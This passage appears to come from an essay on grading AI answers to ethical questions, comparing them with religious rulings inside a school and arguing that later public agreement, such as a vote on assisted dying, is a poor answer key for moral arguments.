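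Answers to ethical questions are in some ways harder to grade than answers to religious ones. Two Hanafi muftis accept many of the same books and can often agree that an argument breaks a rule of the school. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their effects on well-being, and a Kantian, who thinks some duties hold whatever the effects, may not agree on what counts as a reason. Graders could still check whether an answer is faithful to a named theory, as insider graders do for a school. But someone who asks whether it is wrong to lie to a dying friend may not have chosen a theory, whereas a believer has usually chosen a school before asking.

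Reporting how opinion is split is also harder, because no school determines whose opinion counts. Philosophers, doctors and the general public might divide differently over assisted dying, so a model that reports what "most experts" think should name the group and the survey.

Later agreement is also a poor answer key for ethics. A parliament can vote to make assisted dying legal, but opponents can still think it wrong. If most people come to accept it over the next thirty years, they may have understood something that people miss today, or their attitudes may just have changed. A developer can use the result of the vote to grade a model's forecast, but shouldn't treat it as proof that the model's moral argument was right.
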